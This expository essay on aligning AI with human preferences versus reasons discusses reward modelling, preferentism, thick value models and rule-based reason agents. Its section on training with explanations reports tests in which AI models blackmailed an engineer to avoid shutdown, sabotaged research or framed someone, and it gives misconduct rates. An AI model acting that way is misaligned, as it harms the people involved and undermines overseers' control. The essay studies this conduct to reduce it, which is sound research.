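Interpreting people also relies on shared assumptions about rationality, which may not hold for models. If a model answers "A" whichever outcome comes first, pooling its answers from both orders makes it look indifferent between the outcomes. This treats its tendency to answer "A" as an error. That is reasonable for a person filling in a questionnaire, who has no reason to care about the letter. It is probably reasonable for a model too, but it is an assumption about the planner, and researchers have less experience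 of what counts as a mistake for a model.

In other ways, models are much easier to study than people. The experiment on federal judges could only compare groups, because a judge who had decided the case once would remember it. Researchers can give both versions of a case to the same model in separate conversations, hundreds of times, and measure how much the defendant's character affects that model's decisions. They can also train a model to have a known preference and check whether their method finds it, which nobody can do with a person.

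Access to a model's internal activity could help even when behaviour doesn't show which reasons an agent acted on, as with the two women who hoover early, only one of them partly to annoy the neighbour. If two models differed in this way, researchers could try to trace which representations contributed to each decision as it happened. They would still have to establish what those representations mean.

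## Whether aligning AI requires people's reasons or only their preferences

Suppose an AI system watches the corrupt Chancellor and correctly infers that she introduced the sugar tax to help her husband's drinks company. If the system then acts on her motivating reason, it will look for other ways to make him richer, and its help will be corrupt even though it was right about her reason.

Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* divides the problem of aligning AI into a technical problem and the normative problem of which values AI systems ought to be aligned with. Knowing exactly why people act as they do doesn't solve the normative problem, because the reasons that motivate people may not be normative reasons. But some researchers think developers can build well-behaved systems without identifying either kind of reason.

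### The case for preferences alone

Leike and colleagues describe reward modelling as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" if users give enough feedback. A utilitarian and a devout Catholic could each train a reward model by judging behaviour, without having to write down a moral theory. Leike and colleagues compare this to teaching a network to tell cats from dogs. Nobody can define the visual difference precisely, but a network can learn it from enough labelled pictures.

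They also argue that a suitable reward function must exist. If an agent behaves acceptably in any of the possible records of what it sees and does, a function that rewards only those records makes acceptable behaviour the best policy. This is true, but such a function resembles the one that gave the dieter a point for whatever she did. Anyone writing it down would already have to know which behaviour is acceptable.

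The best argument for relying on preferences is that an AI system doesn't need to know why a user approves of an action if it always picks one the user would approve of. It could do this with a reward model that correctly predicted which actions the user would approve of in every situation the system might face. Take the driver who slows down outside a school with a speed camera. If her car correctly predicts what she would approve of near every playground and every camera, it will drive as she wants, whether or not it represents her as caring about children.

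The conclusion follows, but developers never have approvals for every case. They have a sample, and the reward model has to extend it to new situations. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that even choosing the sample takes some theory of value, since there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask about telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise under pressure, and would pick those questions because they already know roughly what integrity is.

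A defender of preferences could reply that an algorithm can pick the questions, as in the method that chose whichever comparisons would most reduce a reward model's uncertainty. But that algorithm can only reduce uncertainty between hypotheses the model can express. If the driver's reward model has no input for children, no choice of questions will lead it to the right hypothesis.

The argument also takes the user's approval as the standard, and the Chancellor would approve of making her husband richer.

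### Preferentism and its critics

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach *preferentist*. They break it down into four claims, which researchers often accept together:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
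3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Their central objection is that people construct preferences from values and reasons. They model a decision in three steps: evaluate, commensurate, decide. Suppose a woman is choosing between a train and a plane. She evaluates the train as comfortable but slow and the plane as cramped but fast. She then commensurates by weighing comfort against time, and time matters more today because she is in a hurry. Finally, she decides to book the plane. Her evaluations, unlike her preference for the plane, suggest that she will take the train once she retires and has plenty of time.

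A reward function with separate weights for comfort and time could represent much of this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a start. They doubt it is enough, partly because many values aren't simple features. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action served that goal.

People also can't always weigh their values against each other. In one of the paper's examples, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this. If it gives the two options the same number, a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't.

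The objection to the second claim is closer to the Chancellor's case. Expected utility theory describes how to satisfy preferences and requires them to be consistent, but it gives no grounds for criticising a consistent preference for cruelty.

Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons. People may stop wanting things that an oppressive society denies them, or come to want things that an addictive product supplies. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. A video app that hooks its users on short clips and then supplies them would do well by that standard.

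### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with normative standards that suit its role. They argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. Raters are usually asked, for example, how well a response follows instructions. A rater may enjoy a cruel joke and still mark it down because she is judging harmlessness. Her motivating reason is that the joke fails the standard, so interpreting a reward model trained on her choice as a model of her own taste gets her reason wrong.

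A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant. If a user asked about emigrating, it would help them understand the choice without pretending to know which option is better. If an angry user asked for help hurting somebody, it might refuse. A designer who wanted only to satisfy the user's present preferences would have no reason to build it that way.

A different reward function for each role would not be enough if the assistant also maximised its total reward across roles. If it could earn 10 points for booking a restaurant but only 4 for helping with a tax return, it would gain by talking the user out of doing their taxes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that have full preferences within each task but none between schedules of tasks. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

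They still accept reward learning for some tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade one value against another, and a reward function for that task can represent those trade-offs. If a system with limited reach learns the function slightly wrong, the damage is limited.

### Which human states should a reward match?

Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that humans value things in several ways, so "learning what people value" is ambiguous. An AI system could try to learn people's choices, their desires and beliefs about what is good, the values their brains unconsciously assign to actions and outcomes, or their reward functions in a biological sense.

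Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food has a positive value and injury a negative one. Ice cream, books and particular friendships aren't in the function, because people have to learn to value them. The term has a different meaning in IRL. An IRL algorithm given data on a woman who buys ice cream every day will assign a reward to ice cream, since that accounts for her choices.

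Butlin judges an alignment target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Innate reward does better on this test than one might expect. A high-reward life would include food, little injury, and probably friendship, if rewarding company requires real friends. It might also include knowledge, since some psychologists and AI researchers think progress in learning is itself rewarding.

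But in standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward as a signal from outside. If the same is true of people, stimulating a person's brain could give them a high-reward life, but many philosophers would not call it a good life. Humans also seem to have several learning systems, which may not share a single reward function.

Like desires and beliefs about what is good, motivating reasons can fail Butlin's test. A man who works every weekend because he wants his father's approval might get it and still have a miserable life.

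### Thick models of value

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead. The sample probably exaggerates the field's reliance on preferences, because Smart and colleagues found the papers by searching for work that cited four well-known articles, at least three of which are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback.

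Edelman and colleagues want to replace preference rankings with *thick models of value*, which include some account of what a value is and how it relates to other values. A ranking that puts career before family is the same whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others, and a thick model should represent the difference. It should also represent shared norms and help a system apply a value in situations nobody has discussed. For example, an assistant might infer that a user who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment, not the longest possible life.

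They are also dissatisfied with the common practice of writing values in ordinary language and leaving a language model to interpret them. For example, a moderation system with a written rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using a slur they are reclaiming.

Economists have tried to repair the preference approach by ignoring choices that people make while addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that economists then need a view about what counts as addiction or adequate information, which they can't get from the preferences. This is a fair objection, but thick models face the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide whether a user's nightly scrolling expresses a value or a craving. The advantage of thick models is that this decision would be explicit. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

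### Agents with explicit reasons

Some researchers have designed agents that represent normative reasons directly. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward by delivering parcels across a narrow bridge. If it walks into someone, that person falls into the water. People in the water drown unless somebody pulls them out.

The robot has a *reason theory*, which consists of rules and an order of priority among them. Each rule links a fact to a kind of action that the fact supports:

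$$\delta_1:\ \text{person on the bridge} \to \text{wait}, \qquad \delta_2:\ \text{person drowning} \to \text{rescue}.$$

Baum and colleagues take their logic from the philosopher John Horty. A rule is *triggered* when its fact is present. It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority supports an incompatible action. The robot looks for a set made up of exactly the triggered rules that are neither defeated nor in conflict with the rest of the set. It then excludes every movement that doesn't fit those rules, and an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses among the remaining movements.

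The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, who objects when it does something wrong and gives the reason. Suppose it has learned both rules but no priority between them. Someone is drowning, and the only way to reach them is across the bridge, where somebody else is standing. The robot picks one of the rules at random and waits, as that rule requires. The judge says that it should have attempted the rescue because a person was drowning. The robot checks that it has this rule and ranks it above the one it followed.

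| Situation | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the bridge | Wait | Wait |
| Person drowning | Rescue | Rescue |
| Both, and the robot can't do both | Either, at random | Rescue |

A single correction settles every later case with the same two facts, whereas a reward model might need many comparisons. But the rules contain no numbers, so the robot would push five people off the bridge to rescue one. The judge could add a rule to correct this, but only if the designers had given the robot a way to register how many people are on the bridge.

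The robot's reasons are unusually easy to identify, because anyone can look up which rule excluded which movement. Baum and colleagues call an action *justified* if the agent's own reasons support it, and *justifiable* if the reasons that actually exist support it. If the robot learned a bad rule, its actions could be justified but not justifiable. Its learner would still be rewarded only for deliveries, so the rules restrict what the robot does without giving it a new goal.

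In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues extend the design to other kinds of AI agent, including language models. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, the original agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. A Moral Advisor, who might be a user or a committee of experts, corrects the rules.

Their example is an AI therapist with a rule to protect private information. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the therapist tells nobody. The advisor objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the system adds a rule to report such risks, with priority over privacy. The next time, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The system has a rule to follow patients' wishes but no priority between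 that rule and the new one, so the choice goes back to the underlying agent.

Neither paper reports a full evaluation. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations and say that the quality of the rules depends on the quality of the feedback.

### Training with explanations

Developers can also put reasons into training data without formal logic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude, Anthropic's language model. In earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, some AI models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main experiments averaged Claude Sonnet 4's results on three such tests, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

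| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well and discusses the ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

To produce the responses that discussed ethics, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and respecting established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The advice data were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give good advice. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader check for misconduct than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests.

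The fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence that something in the fuller responses helped, because the AI behaved well in both sets of examples. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, since results were similar when researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set. But the responses may have differed in more than their reasons. The instructions also encouraged deference and honesty, so the model may have picked up a more cautious character. In the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. A stricter experiment would keep conduct and length the same and replace the good reasons with irrelevant ones.

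In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories described their characters' reasons, but Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user sees, so the experiments don't show that Claude acted on the reasons it had learned to give. It might have learned good behaviour and good explanations separately, which is also possible for reward models trained on annotators' rationales. The reasons came from Anthropic's constitution and Claude's own writing, and weren't inferred from people's choices. The results therefore support teaching an AI system normative reasons, but they don't show that recovering people's motivating reasons would work better than learning their preferences.

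One result does count against relying on learned preferences. The researchers also tried selecting training examples with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training, and this worked even less well than selecting examples of good conduct. They think the preference model was badly calibrated for such dilemmas. It had learned what people approve of in some situations but was a poor guide in others, and the argument for using preferences alone depends on this problem not arising.

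### Whose reasons count

One advantage of using preferences is that people can agree about a choice while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Two raters may both reject an insulting answer, one because it is unkind and the other because it is unprofessional. A reward model can use their agreement without including either reason, whereas the designer of a reason theory has to include one or both, which may start an unnecessary dispute.

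Reasons become more useful when people disagree about the choice itself. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a community divided over harmful speech. One side wants free speech to help people find the truth, and the other wants limits to protect dignity and safety. Their opposite rankings give them nothing to discuss, but if they know each other's reasons, they can look for a rule that protects debate and still deals with threats.

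Collecting preferences doesn't avoid the question of whose count, which Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

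$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but equal weights can give bad results when developers apply them to raters' answers. If most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements won't avoid it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it. In another example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but the developer could still give the copyright holders a veto.

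Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a *contractualist* approach, in which the people affected negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system. They expect people to agree on a limited set of norms more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. Where no agreement exists, developers could use norms that people would accept if they negotiated. This is practical, but a developer who works out what everyone would accept could easily favour their own view.

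The AI therapist's rules don't specify whether it should report the danger when a patient asks it not to. Clinicians, patients and a hospital's lawyers might each decide differently, and in Jahn and colleagues' design the Moral Advisor makes the final decision.
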